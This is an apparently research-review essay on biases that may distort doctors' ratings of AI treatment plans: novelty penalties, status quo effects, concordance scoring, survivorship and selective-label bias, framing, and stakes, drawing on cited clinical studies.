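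Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misunderstand very novel ideas because they interpret them using knowledge that no longer applies. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that very novel research really does have less impact on average. Nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping its quality the same. As evidence against the simpler explanation, they note that scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than other scores, although novel projects should include more failures and more breakthroughs. That argument isn't very strong, because an evaluator who can't tell future breakthroughs from failures would sensibly give them all similar scores.

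The penalty for novelty did not differ significantly between evaluators whose expertise was close to a proposal's topic and those whose expertise was distant. If specialists were defending their field's customs, one would expect them to penalize novelty more than outsiders did. Closer evaluators did give lower scores overall, by about one point between the most distant evaluator and the closest. This also complicates AI ratings, because a panel of subspecialists may give an AI plan low scores simply because they see more of its faults.

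It is unclear how much of this applies to treatment. Grant applicants are supposed to propose something new, so a penalty for novelty is more surprising in grant review than in a clinic. Doctors also have better reasons than grant reviewers to be wary of novelty, because a failed treatment can injure a patient rather than just waste money.

### Do more options favour the default?

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, looked for status quo bias by sending 287 family physicians the case of a patient with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. Half of the physicians decided whether to start a new drug, and the other half had a choice of two similar drugs or neither.

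With one drug available, 72% of physicians prescribed it, but with two available, only 53% prescribed either. This is odd, because physicians who preferred the first drug to nothing could still prescribe it. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that the difficulty of choosing between the drugs led some physicians to avoid the decision. They found similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons setting priorities for artery surgery, and among 41 legislators deciding on hospital closures. They said such effects are often mild.

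Later studies did not reproduce the result. The table shows the share of physicians who chose a new drug.

| Study | Physicians | Case | One new drug offered | Two new drugs offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 287 | Osteoarthritis | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | 192 | Osteoarthritis | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues | 402 | Hip osteoarthritis | 57.5% | 67.8% |
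| Altinger and colleagues | 267 of the same 402 | Back pain | 30.5% | 55.2% |

Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, found no overall effect of offering a second drug, but they did find the 1995 pattern among physicians who did not supervise medical students. In that group, 33.3% put off prescribing when there was one drug and 63% did when there were two. The p-value was 0.040, which is weak evidence because the study also examined several other physician characteristics, including workload and fatigue.

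Altinger and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies of this question, a randomised trial with US primary care physicians in May 2024. Each physician considered two patients. The existing plan for the patient with hip pain was to refer him to a surgeon, and the alternative was to also start a new anti-inflammatory drug. The existing plan for the patient with back pain was another three days of an opioid, and an alert suggested one to four anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

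Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one and 62.1% when they saw two or more. After adjustment, the odds of choosing an alternative were 1.90 times as high with two or more (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). For back pain, the share of physicians choosing an anti-inflammatory was 55.2% with two on the list, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. Random choice would have produced 67%, 75% and 80%, so physicians were not simply picking at random from a longer list. Altinger and colleagues suggest that several drugs of the same kind may have looked like a recommendation.

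In the trial, women made up 58.0% of the group that saw one alternative and 41.1% of the other group. Chance would produce an imbalance this large in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The organisers excluded 49 physicians after randomisation for rushing or failing attention checks, which may have contributed to the imbalance. If men and women answered these cases differently, the imbalance could explain part of the effect.

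Altinger and colleagues reported no evidence of status quo bias, but they tested only whether doctors are more likely to choose the existing plan when they have more alternatives. Their trial had no neutral version in which the opioid and the anti-inflammatory were both new options. When there was one alternative, 69.5% of physicians kept the opioid, but the trial can't show how many did so because it was already the plan.

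These studies are more relevant to whether doctors accept an AI's advice than to how they rate it. If Altinger's result holds for AI, a system that lists two similar alternatives to usual care will change more decisions than one that lists a single alternative, though its medical advice might be no better.

### Scoring AI by its agreement with doctors

Many researchers assess AI treatment advice by its concordance, the share of cases in which it matches the doctors' choice. In cancer care, they usually compare the advice with the decision of a tumour board, a team of specialists who meet to plan each patient's treatment. Concordance favours the status quo even if no doctor is biased, because it treats the doctors' decision as the correct answer.

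Suppose a board chooses the best plan for 80 patients out of 100. An AI that always copied the board would have 100% concordance with it, higher than the 80% of an AI that chose the best plan for every patient.

A concordance of 80% also doesn't determine the AI's accuracy. If the board was right for 80 of 100 patients, the AI could be right for anywhere from 60 to 100. It is right for 60 if its 20 disagreements are all about patients for whom the board was right, and could be right for all 100 if they are all about patients for whom the board was wrong.

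IBM's Watson for Oncology, an older kind of system than today's language models, is the main historical example. It drew on US guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to sort treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of it from five countries, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Concordance was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places with limited access to the recommended treatments.

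The wide range in Watson's agreement rates reflects differences in patients and hospitals as much as it reflects Watson itself. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites research in China where Watson agreed with doctors on 96.9% of lung cancers but only 79.0% of breast cancers, and economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement. Disagreement for economic reasons doesn't show that Watson was wrong about which drug works best.

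The choice of doctors matters too. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, and Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, both compared Watson with the team at their own hospital in Incheon. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. The lower figure could mean that Watson's recommendations for those patients were poor, that the team's were, or that more than one treatment was reasonable.

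Researchers can also raise concordance by using a looser definition of a match. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if Watson labelled the team's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration". A case could therefore count as a match even when Watson ranked another treatment higher. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that one version of a different system, Lung Cancer Assistant, matched the recorded treatment exactly in 27% of cases, and in 76% when partial matches counted.

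Concordance means even less once doctors have seen the AI's advice. The same review reports that breast cancer teams agreed with OncoDoc2, a guideline-based system, in 72.9% of cases when they didn't use it and 93.4% when they did. The increase could mean that the teams learned from the guidelines or that they deferred to the system, and only learning would be good for patients.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, examined the prognosis of patients with gastric cancer as well as agreement between Watson and the team. Outcomes are a better standard than the team's opinion, but comparing past patients can still mislead. Watson and doctors tend to disagree more about advanced disease, so patients whose doctors disagreed with Watson may do worse whichever treatment they receive.

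Low concordance can still help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, because it gives a rough idea of how often staff would have to overrule the advice or change what they do, although it can't show which of the two they should do.

### What oncologists would do with a different plan

Becker's Hospital Review describes a Harvard Medical School survey of 204 oncologists from November 2022 to July 2023. The most common response to an AI choosing a different treatment from the one they would recommend, given by 36.8%, was to present both plans and let the patient decide. Andrew Hantel, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign that many physicians are unsure how to act when an AI disagrees with them.

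The oncologists' answer suggests more openness than a strong status quo bias would allow, but it is only a stated intention. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians working through actual cases rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment. The oncologists could also offer a plan they think poorly of, so the survey doesn't show what score they would have given it.

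Leaving the choice to the patient may not remove the bias either. The oncologist still has to describe the two plans, and if she calls one the usual treatment, the patient may prefer it for that reason alone.

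## Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from the cases that passed through some filter and ignoring those that did not. A doctor who judges usual care by the patients who came back to her clinic may think it works better than it does, and then score an unfamiliar AI plan too low by comparison. Filtering can also make usual care look worse than it is. No published experiment appears to have measured this bias in doctors' ratings of AI plans, and the systematic reviews contain no study of it. The reasons to expect it are arithmetic and evidence about related problems.

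*How should we interpret conclusions of TKI-stopping studies* critiques research on leukaemia patients who stop taking their drugs, and explains survivorship bias with a marathon. A thousand people start, 200 pass a cameraman at kilometre 30, and 100 finish. The cameraman doesn't know how many started, so he concludes that half of all runners finish, when only a tenth do. Patients who had responded well for eight years before stopping their drugs were like the runners at kilometre 30, because anyone whose treatment had failed sooner was already out of the group.

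### Patients who don't come back

Suppose a doctor gives the usual treatment to 200 patients and it works for half of them. Of the 100 who respond, 90 return for follow-up. Of the 100 who don't respond, only 40 return, because the rest have died, changed doctors or given up on the treatment. She sees 130 patients, and the treatment has worked for 90 of them:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 40} \approx 69\%.$$

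An AI then recommends a new treatment that worked for 55% of similar patients in a trial with complete follow-up. The new treatment is five percentage points better, but it looks 14 points worse to this doctor. More experience wouldn't help, since she would still see a success rate of about 69% with 2,000 patients.

She mistakenly compares a filtered figure with an unfiltered one. If she had used both treatments herself, and patients had returned at the same rates, both figures would be too high, but the new treatment's would still be higher. The table shows this for three patterns of follow-up, each leaving her with 130 of the 200 patients on the usual treatment.

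| Who returns | Apparent success of the usual treatment (truly 50%) | Apparent success of the new one, had she used it (truly 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of responders, 40% of non-responders | 69% | 73% |
| 65% of both | 50% | 55% |
| 40% of responders, 90% of non-responders | 31% | 35% |

The bias is therefore mainly a problem for plans that the rater knows only from reading, as she will with many unconventional plans.

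She could guard against this bias by counting the missing patients. If none of the 70 responded, the usual treatment worked for 45% of her patients, and if all of them did, it worked for 80%. The true rate could be anywhere in that range, so her experience can't show that the usual treatment works for more than 55%. She might still have a good reason to rate the new plan lower, for instance if her patients are sicker than those in the trial.

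Researchers have found this kind of filter in their own follow-up data, which are probably more complete than a doctor's memory. Czeisler, Wiley and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering survivorship bias in longitudinal mental health surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic*, point out that a large UK study reporting a decline in symptoms had left out nearly 40% of its respondents because they had completed too few follow-up surveys. In their own surveys, they found that people whose anxiety or depression got worse were more likely to miss later rounds. *Response to Adamson et al. (2020)* makes a similar criticism of a British clinic's report on therapy for chronic fatigue, in which 31% of 995 patients provided no data at the end of treatment or three months later.

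Doctors overestimate the benefits of common treatments, though probably for a reason other than survivorship bias. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, surveyed 542 US clinicians. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the median clinician put the chance that warfarin would prevent a stroke within a year at 50%, while the evidence supports 1% at most. If filtered experience were the cause, we would expect practising clinicians to overestimate more than trainees, but the two groups did not differ significantly. In addition, 70% of the clinicians put the chance of preventing a stroke higher than the chance of having one. Missing patients can't explain that inconsistency, but Morgan and colleagues favour an explanation that can, which is that clinicians confuse a relative reduction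 in risk with an absolute one.

### The clinician's illusion

In other illnesses, doctors stop seeing their successes, because patients who recover have no reason to come back. In *The Clinician's Illusion* (1984), Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen described how clinicians tend to assume that an illness runs the same course in everyone who gets it as in their current patients, who are disproportionately the ones who stay ill.

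Suppose 100 people a year develop an illness. Eighty recover after three months and 20 stay ill for five years. On any given day, about 20 people have the short form (80 × 0.25) and 100 have the long form (20 × 5). If a doctor sees everyone who is ill that day, 83% of her patients will have the long form, even though 80% of the people who get the illness recover after three months.

*More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* describes the same pattern in psychiatry, where recurrent and chronic cases make up most of the illness at any one time. It adds that if trials have mostly recruited patients with short-lived illness, they may have overestimated how well treatments work, since chronic cases are harder to treat. In that case, a doctor who doubts that a trial's result will hold for her own patients may be right.

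The illusion's effect on ratings is hard to predict. A doctor who mostly sees usual care failing might welcome anything new and score an unconventional plan too high. Or she might decide that the illness barely responds to treatment and give every ambitious plan a low score.

Sengupta and Panda describe survivorship bias as a focus on successful examples that ignores failures, but they don't explain why dermatologists would overlook their failures. Psoriasis and atopic dermatitis are long-lasting diseases, and a patient whose skin has not cleared has good reason to return. The dermatologists in their study may therefore have underrated usual care, which would have raised o3's scores.

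### Judging care by its result

Survivorship bias is easily confused with three other biases:

- Outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the doctor could have known when she made it.
- Hindsight bias: believing, after learning the result, that it was easier to foresee than it was.
- Publication bias: a distortion of the literature that arises because researchers and journals publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

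Publication bias is the closest of these to survivorship bias, but the missing cases are studies instead of patients. It probably makes new treatments look better than they are, because published trials include too few failures. If it affected the research behind o3's plans, Gemini may have scored those plans too high.

Outcome bias can occur even when no cases are missing. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient, either temporarily or permanently. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International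 Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992), a report of a meeting where Cheney presented the work.

Changing the harm from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" verdicts by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some of the effect may have been reasonable, because a permanent injury could be a sign of a mistake that the case summary left out. But the question was whether the care described met the standard of prudent practice, and that care was the same within each pair.

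Cheney's group also found that pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about the quality of care when the injury was temporary, but fairly well when it was permanent. Cooper reports that a shared tendency to condemn care after a permanent injury could explain the better agreement. If so, a shared bias made the reviewers look more reliable.

Outcome bias could raise the rating of an unconventional plan in a test that uses old cases. If the rater knows that the patient did badly on usual care, she may favour any different plan. If the patient did well, she may see no reason to depart from usual care.

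### Treatments that leave no cases

A doctor who has never given a treatment has no memories of it working or failing in her own patients. Similarly, doctors see few outcomes from continuing a treatment they usually stop. For example, many patients remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest, and doctors often withdraw life support when they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm their prediction.

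Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how patients would have fared without this practice. Of 2,391 patients at one US centre, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each of these deaths, and each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more.

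A criterion that needs only one optimist in a small group is easy to meet. All the experts put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, and at 5% or more in only 5%. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway. But nobody can check the estimates, and the experts had learned to make such judgements in a field where patients like these rarely get the chance to recover. They also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Without the experts' estimates, the data show only that between 26% and 86% of all the patients could have had a good outcome.

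Suppose an AI recommends another week of life support for a patient with poor early signs. A doctor who remembers only deaths among similar patients will judge the plan futile. She may well be right, but those deaths are weak evidence of futility if most followed a decision to stop treatment.

### What AI learns from the same records

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A defendant can fail to appear in court only if a judge has released him, so court records can't show whether the jailed defendants would have appeared.

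De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe formally what a model learns from such records. Let $Y$ be the result, $X$ the facts about the person and $D = 1$ the human decision that makes the result visible. The developer wants $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of the result for people with those facts, but the model learns $P(Y \mid X, D = 1)$, the chance among those of them for whom someone made that decision. In treatment records, $D = 1$ means doctors gave the treatment. If they reserve a new drug for patients for whom everything else has failed, it may look weak in the records even if it would work well as a first choice. If they never use it, the records contain no results for it.

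*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong in diagnosis. The researchers trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict which patients would then have an artery opened or bypassed. Given one patient who had such a procedure and one who did not, they ranked the pair correctly 74% to 77% of the time. For patients whom doctors had not tested, the researchers instead checked the models against serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. The models ranked these pairs correctly only 38% to 48% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance.

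The likely reason is that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG could therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the ECG would learn to treat a normal one as a sign of disease. The two groups had different outcome measures, which might explain some of the drop. But models trained on types of heart attack that are easier to detect on an ECG still ranked 68% to 71% of pairs of untested patients correctly on the same outcome measure.

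Expert opinion can fill some of the gaps in the records. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the cardiac arrest experts' estimates for patients whose outcomes were missing. But making their model agree more closely with the experts on these patients generally made it less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. A model trained this way could also pick up any pessimism the experts share.

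An AI trained on hospital records is a poor check on doctors' experience, because both are based only on the results of treatments that doctors chose. Language models also learn from reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. This gives them an advantage in judging an unconventional plan, provided someone has run and published a trial of it.

### An experiment that would measure the bias

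Rating studies are not usually designed to detect survivorship bias. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists scored 237 plans written by AI systems and oncologists for correctness, currency, safety, readability and completeness, without knowing who wrote them. This blinding prevents favouritism towards people or machines, but the oncologists still compare each plan with the patients they remember.

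A direct test could use an invented disease and the 200 patients from the earlier example. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to one of three groups:

- Complete records: the results for all 200 patients.
- Partial records with a warning: the 130 patients who returned, and a note that 90% of responders and 40% of non-responders come back.
- Partial records without a warning: the same 130 patients and no note.

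Every doctor would score the same AI plan, which recommends the new treatment and cites its 55% success rate in the trial. The doctors without a warning would probably score it lower than those with complete records, but that would show only that the incomplete records misled them. The doctors with the warning have enough information to correct the figure, since 90 is 90% of 100 and 40 is 40% of 100. If they too score the plan lower than the doctors with complete records, they are neglecting the missing patients, and the difference in scores measures the bias.

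The doctors should also estimate how often the usual treatment works. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the result for every patient and still misjudged a drug, so complete records may not be enough for an accurate estimate.

A second version of the experiment would reverse the return rates, so that the partial records make the usual treatment look worse than it is. Survivorship bias should then raise the new plan's score, while status quo bias should lower it in both versions.

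## Framing by wording, length and stakes

Framing, the best studied of the five biases, clearly affects doctors. They judge the same trial result as better or worse depending on whether it is described in terms of survivors or deaths. It is less clear whether the length or style of an AI plan changes its score, because researchers who varied these features usually changed the content too. In one hospital, doctors chose machine-made plans less often when real patients were going to receive them, and caution explains only part of the difference.

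### What counts as framing

Strictly speaking, framing requires two descriptions that contain the same information but lead to different judgements. One way to check is to ask whether a reader of either could work out the other. Suppose an AI writes that a lung nodule has a 60% chance of being cancer. The doctor can deduce that it has a 40% chance of being benign, so it is framing if she would score the biopsy plan lower after reading the 40% figure instead. If the AI adds that the nodule has grown since last year, she has learned something new and may be right to change her score.

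Many changes in presentation fail this test because they give the doctor relevant information. Reasons and citations give her something to check, and knowing that an AI wrote the recommendation may help her anticipate its errors. Even a choice between equivalent phrases can be informative. A surgeon who says that nine in ten patients survive an operation probably favours it more than one who says that one in ten dies, and a listener may sensibly take that into account. In an experiment, the wording is chosen at random and doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the treatment, but the participants don't know that.

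### Survivors and deaths

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of dying during treatment. Some participants read that out of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Others read the equivalent numbers of survivors (90, 68 and 34). All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when they read about survivors. *Puzzle*, a short summary of the experiment, reports that 84% of doctors chose surgery after reading about survival and 50% after reading about mortality.

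McNeil and colleagues also varied whether participants knew which treatment was which, and whether they saw life expectancy or the chances of survival at three dates. Both changes affected the choice, but neither is framing in the strict sense, because each changed the information participants had. A doctor who learns that a treatment is surgery can draw on what else she knows about surgery, and the chances of survival at three dates aren't enough to calculate life expectancy.

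In the classic framing experiments, people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. *Numbers do not add up* points out that choices between medical treatments show the reverse, since the risky option (surgery) is more popular when the description is positive. The usual theory of framing is therefore a poor guide to which AI plans would benefit from which wording.

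A 2011 survey, one of the five framing studies that Saposnik and colleagues reviewed, was closer to a rating task. Perneger and Agoritsas asked 1,439 doctors in Geneva to compare a new HIV drug with an old one, using the results of a hypothetical trial. The new drug saved more lives but had more digestive side effects. Each doctor saw the benefit in one of six formats, chosen at random. The table shows four of them.

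| What the doctors read | Judged the new drug better |
|---|---|
| 96% survived on the new drug, 94% on the old | 51.8% |
| 4% died on the new drug, 6% on the old | 68.3% |
| The new drug reduced mortality by a third | 93.8% |
| All three statements | 69.8% |

The 16.5-point gap between the first two rows is framing in the strict sense, because each statement implies the other. The 93.8% is harder to interpret, because a reduction of a third could mean a fall from 6% to 4% or from 60% to 40%, and a doctor weighing lives against side effects needs to know which. The doctors who saw only the relative figure had less information than the others, yet nearly all of them judged the drug better.

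Medical training did not appear to protect doctors from framing. The survey also included 1,121 recently discharged patients, whose answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' in any format. Perneger and Agoritsas used the doctors who saw all three statements as the benchmark, and death rates alone led to almost the same judgment. That makes death rates a sensible default, though doctors who see all three statements could still be wrong.

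An AI that writes "cuts deaths by a third" could outscore one that recommends the same drug but reports the death rates with and without it, even though the rates are more useful. Describing benefits in relative terms would raise ratings for any plan with a large relative benefit, conventional or not. Comparisons of AI systems would favour those that habitually do this.

### Instructions and flags

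Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the wording of AI advice. In their online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

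Some participants got no AI advice, and the rest got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately biased. The biased model suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction (the model thinks you should call the police) or a flag (the model has flagged this call for risk of violence). The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians, where 1 means no effect on the odds of calling the police.

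| Advice | Man is African-American rather than white | Man is Muslim rather than religion not mentioned | AI suggests the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without AI, the clinicians showed no significant bias by race or religion. Biased AI instructions made them significantly more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, while biased AI flags had no significant effect. The non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical experience did not seem to protect against biased instructions.

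A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough direct comparison. Clinicians followed the biased model's suggestion to call the police far more when it was phrased as an instruction, with an odds ratio 3.2 times as high (95% interval about 1.8 to 6.0). The odds ratio for race alone was only 1.4 times as high (0.8 to 2.4). It is fairly certain that the wording changed how closely clinicians followed the AI, but less certain how much racial disparity the flags prevented.

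The softer wording of the flags may make clinicians less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. The odds ratio for following the unbiased model was 2.74 with instructions and 1.57 with flags, though this difference could be due to chance.

Adam and colleagues call this framing, but an instruction conveys slightly more than a flag. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that a system must presuppose value judgements to recommend an action, and that supplying only evidence leaves more of those judgements to the user. Unlike a flag, "Call the police" implies that the risk is high enough to justify the police. The difference is small here because the participants already had a rule linking violence to the police. But the advice also differed when the model detected no danger, as one group read a recommendation to send medical help and the other saw no flag.

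The result suggests that doctors reading treatment plans may accept "start with a PET scan" more readily than "a PET scan would show whether the nodule is active". But they wouldn't necessarily give the instruction a higher score, and a rater with time to reflect might even mark it down as overconfident.

Later work has mostly tested explanations, which add information. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a single diagnosis.

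The radiologists also repeated GPT-4's errors more often when they saw the ranked list. When its first choice was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two formats. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and its first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, so a few tempting errors could explain much of the gap. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

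### Length and style

Language models tend to write more than busy professionals do. In Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, 224 people in Germany compared two answers to a question from an online health forum. A physiotherapist's answer was about 55 words in two short paragraphs, and ChatGPT-4's was about 290 words in three numbered sections with eight bullet points. 86% of participants found the AI's answer more empathetic, and 87% found it easier to understand.

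Most of these raters were not health professionals, though 37% had a degree in a health-related field. Having such a degree made no significant difference to their preference. Three practising physiotherapists separately rated the clinical quality out of five. They gave the human answer a median of 2 for accuracy and 2 for comprehensiveness, and the AI's answer a median of 3 for accuracy and 5 for comprehensiveness.

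This is not evidence of framing, because the two answers differed in content. The physiotherapist recommended a back care programme in general terms, while ChatGPT described specific exercises and how to do them. A rater who wanted to know what to do next had good reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and structure from the effect of better communication. The study also used only one question, and every rater read the physiotherapist's answer first. Schulz and colleagues think any contrast between the two answers would more likely have hurt ChatGPT, but a detailed answer could just as easily look better right after a very brief one.

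To test the effect of length alone, researchers would have to pad the physiotherapist's advice to 290 words without adding anything useful, or cut the AI's answer to 55 words while keeping every exercise. Cutting it that far may be impossible, which suggests that some of the extra length was useful.

Other evidence suggests that experts don't reward length for its own sake. The human experts in *The Unreliable Judges* did not score longer answers higher. In the radiology experiment, radiologists were right 9.7 percentage points more often with step-by-step explanations, which averaged 189 words, than with ranked lists, which averaged 209. Neither study shows how doctors would score a padded treatment plan.

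In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) changed the description of the patient instead of the advice. Their raters, 36 medical students whom they call clinicians, decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as a test or a referral. The students' recommendations stayed mostly the same when the tone of a case changed, for example through extra hedging ("sort of", "maybe") or exclamations.

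The results changed when AI rewrote the whole case. For 100 cases, one copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and questioned another copy playing the patient, and GPT-4 then summarised the patient's replies. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often, and resources 20% less often, than those who read the original cases.

The most likely explanation is missing information. The AI patient answered only what the AI doctor asked, one plain sentence at a time, and the AI doctor stopped asking once it was confident of a diagnosis. Any symptom it didn't ask about could be missing from the summary. Gourabathina and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have left out relevant facts or played down symptoms. If so, the rewriting was at fault, and the students were right to be less worried by what they read.

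They also report that the students reversed individual recommendations about 20% more than the AI models did. Part of that is probably noise, because no student saw two versions of the same case, so each comparison involved different people. If two students each say yes half the time and agree with a kappa of 0.3, which is typical of this study, they will disagree on 35% of cases even when the text is identical. But noise can't explain why the recommendations shifted so consistently towards managing at home.

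The study also does not establish Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that AI models are more sensitive to tone than people are. They measured stability by mutual information, which is how much one set of answers reveals about another. This measure is low for any rater who nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that answers yes in 2% of cases and never changes its answers scores 0.14 bits. A person who answers yes in half of cases and reverses one answer in five scores 0.28 bits, and so appears more stable.

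### What restyling removes and adds

Rewriting every plan in a common format, as Sengupta and Panda did, reduces the influence of style and hides some clues to who wrote the plan. But it can also make a tentative suggestion sound firm and remove medical content. For example, a doctor might write, "I'd lean towards a PET scan, but go straight to biopsy if she might not come back." If this becomes "Order a PET scan, then a biopsy if positive," the rewrite omits the advice to go straight to biopsy if the patient might not return.

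One safeguard is to list the drugs, doses, timings and conditions in each plan before and after rewriting, and compare the lists. The lists should include expressions of doubt, because they are easy to mistake for style.

Restyling the recommendations helps when researchers want to compare the medical knowledge of two systems. But if a hospital is deciding which system to buy, its doctors will be reading that system's own text, so a plan that is hard to follow deserves a lower score.

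### When the patients are real

Most doctors who rate AI advice know that no patient will receive it. In 2021, before language models were in wide use, a Toronto cancer centre tested whether this knowledge affects their ratings. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared prostate cancer radiotherapy plans made by people with plans made by a machine learning system. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Outperforms Humans in Creating Cancer Treatments* (2021), the system searched a database of 99 earlier patients for those most similar to the new patient and inferred a plan from their treatments.

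In the simulation phase, radiation oncologists chose between the two plans for each of 50 patients who had already been treated. In the second phase, they did the same for 50 patients who were about to start treatment, and the hospital used the plan they chose. The table combines figures from the paper, Bassett's *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (2021), and UroToday's *ASTRO 2022*, which reports a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers. The "better" plan is the one that followed clinical guidelines more closely.

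| Oncologists' decision | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Better plan chosen, whoever made it | 85% | 72% |
| Machine's plan chosen when it was better | 92% | 71% |

The oncologists found the machine's plans about as acceptable as before but chose them much less often, 61% of the time instead of 83% (p = 0.02, according to Hospital Healthcare). With 50 patients in each phase, the true drop could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points.

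The oncologists were blinded to which plan came from the machine, but they could still guess. Bassett quotes the researchers' finding that when oncologists chose the worse plan, their preference depended on where they thought it came from. UroToday's account of the talk includes a case where an oncologist chose the machine's plan, which was the better one, apparently believing that a person had made it.

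Higher stakes alone are not a good reason to change one's choice between two plans. Suppose an oncologist thinks the machine's plan is better with probability $p$. Choosing it brings a gain $G$ if she is right and a loss $L$ if she is wrong, so she should choose it when

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

Both $G$ and $L$ are larger for a real patient than in an exercise. If both grow by the same factor, the factor cancels and the doctor's choice stays the same. She has a reason to switch only if the higher stakes lead her to look more closely, she knows more about the patient, or she thinks the AI's plan could have a hidden fault that makes $L$ grow faster than $G$.

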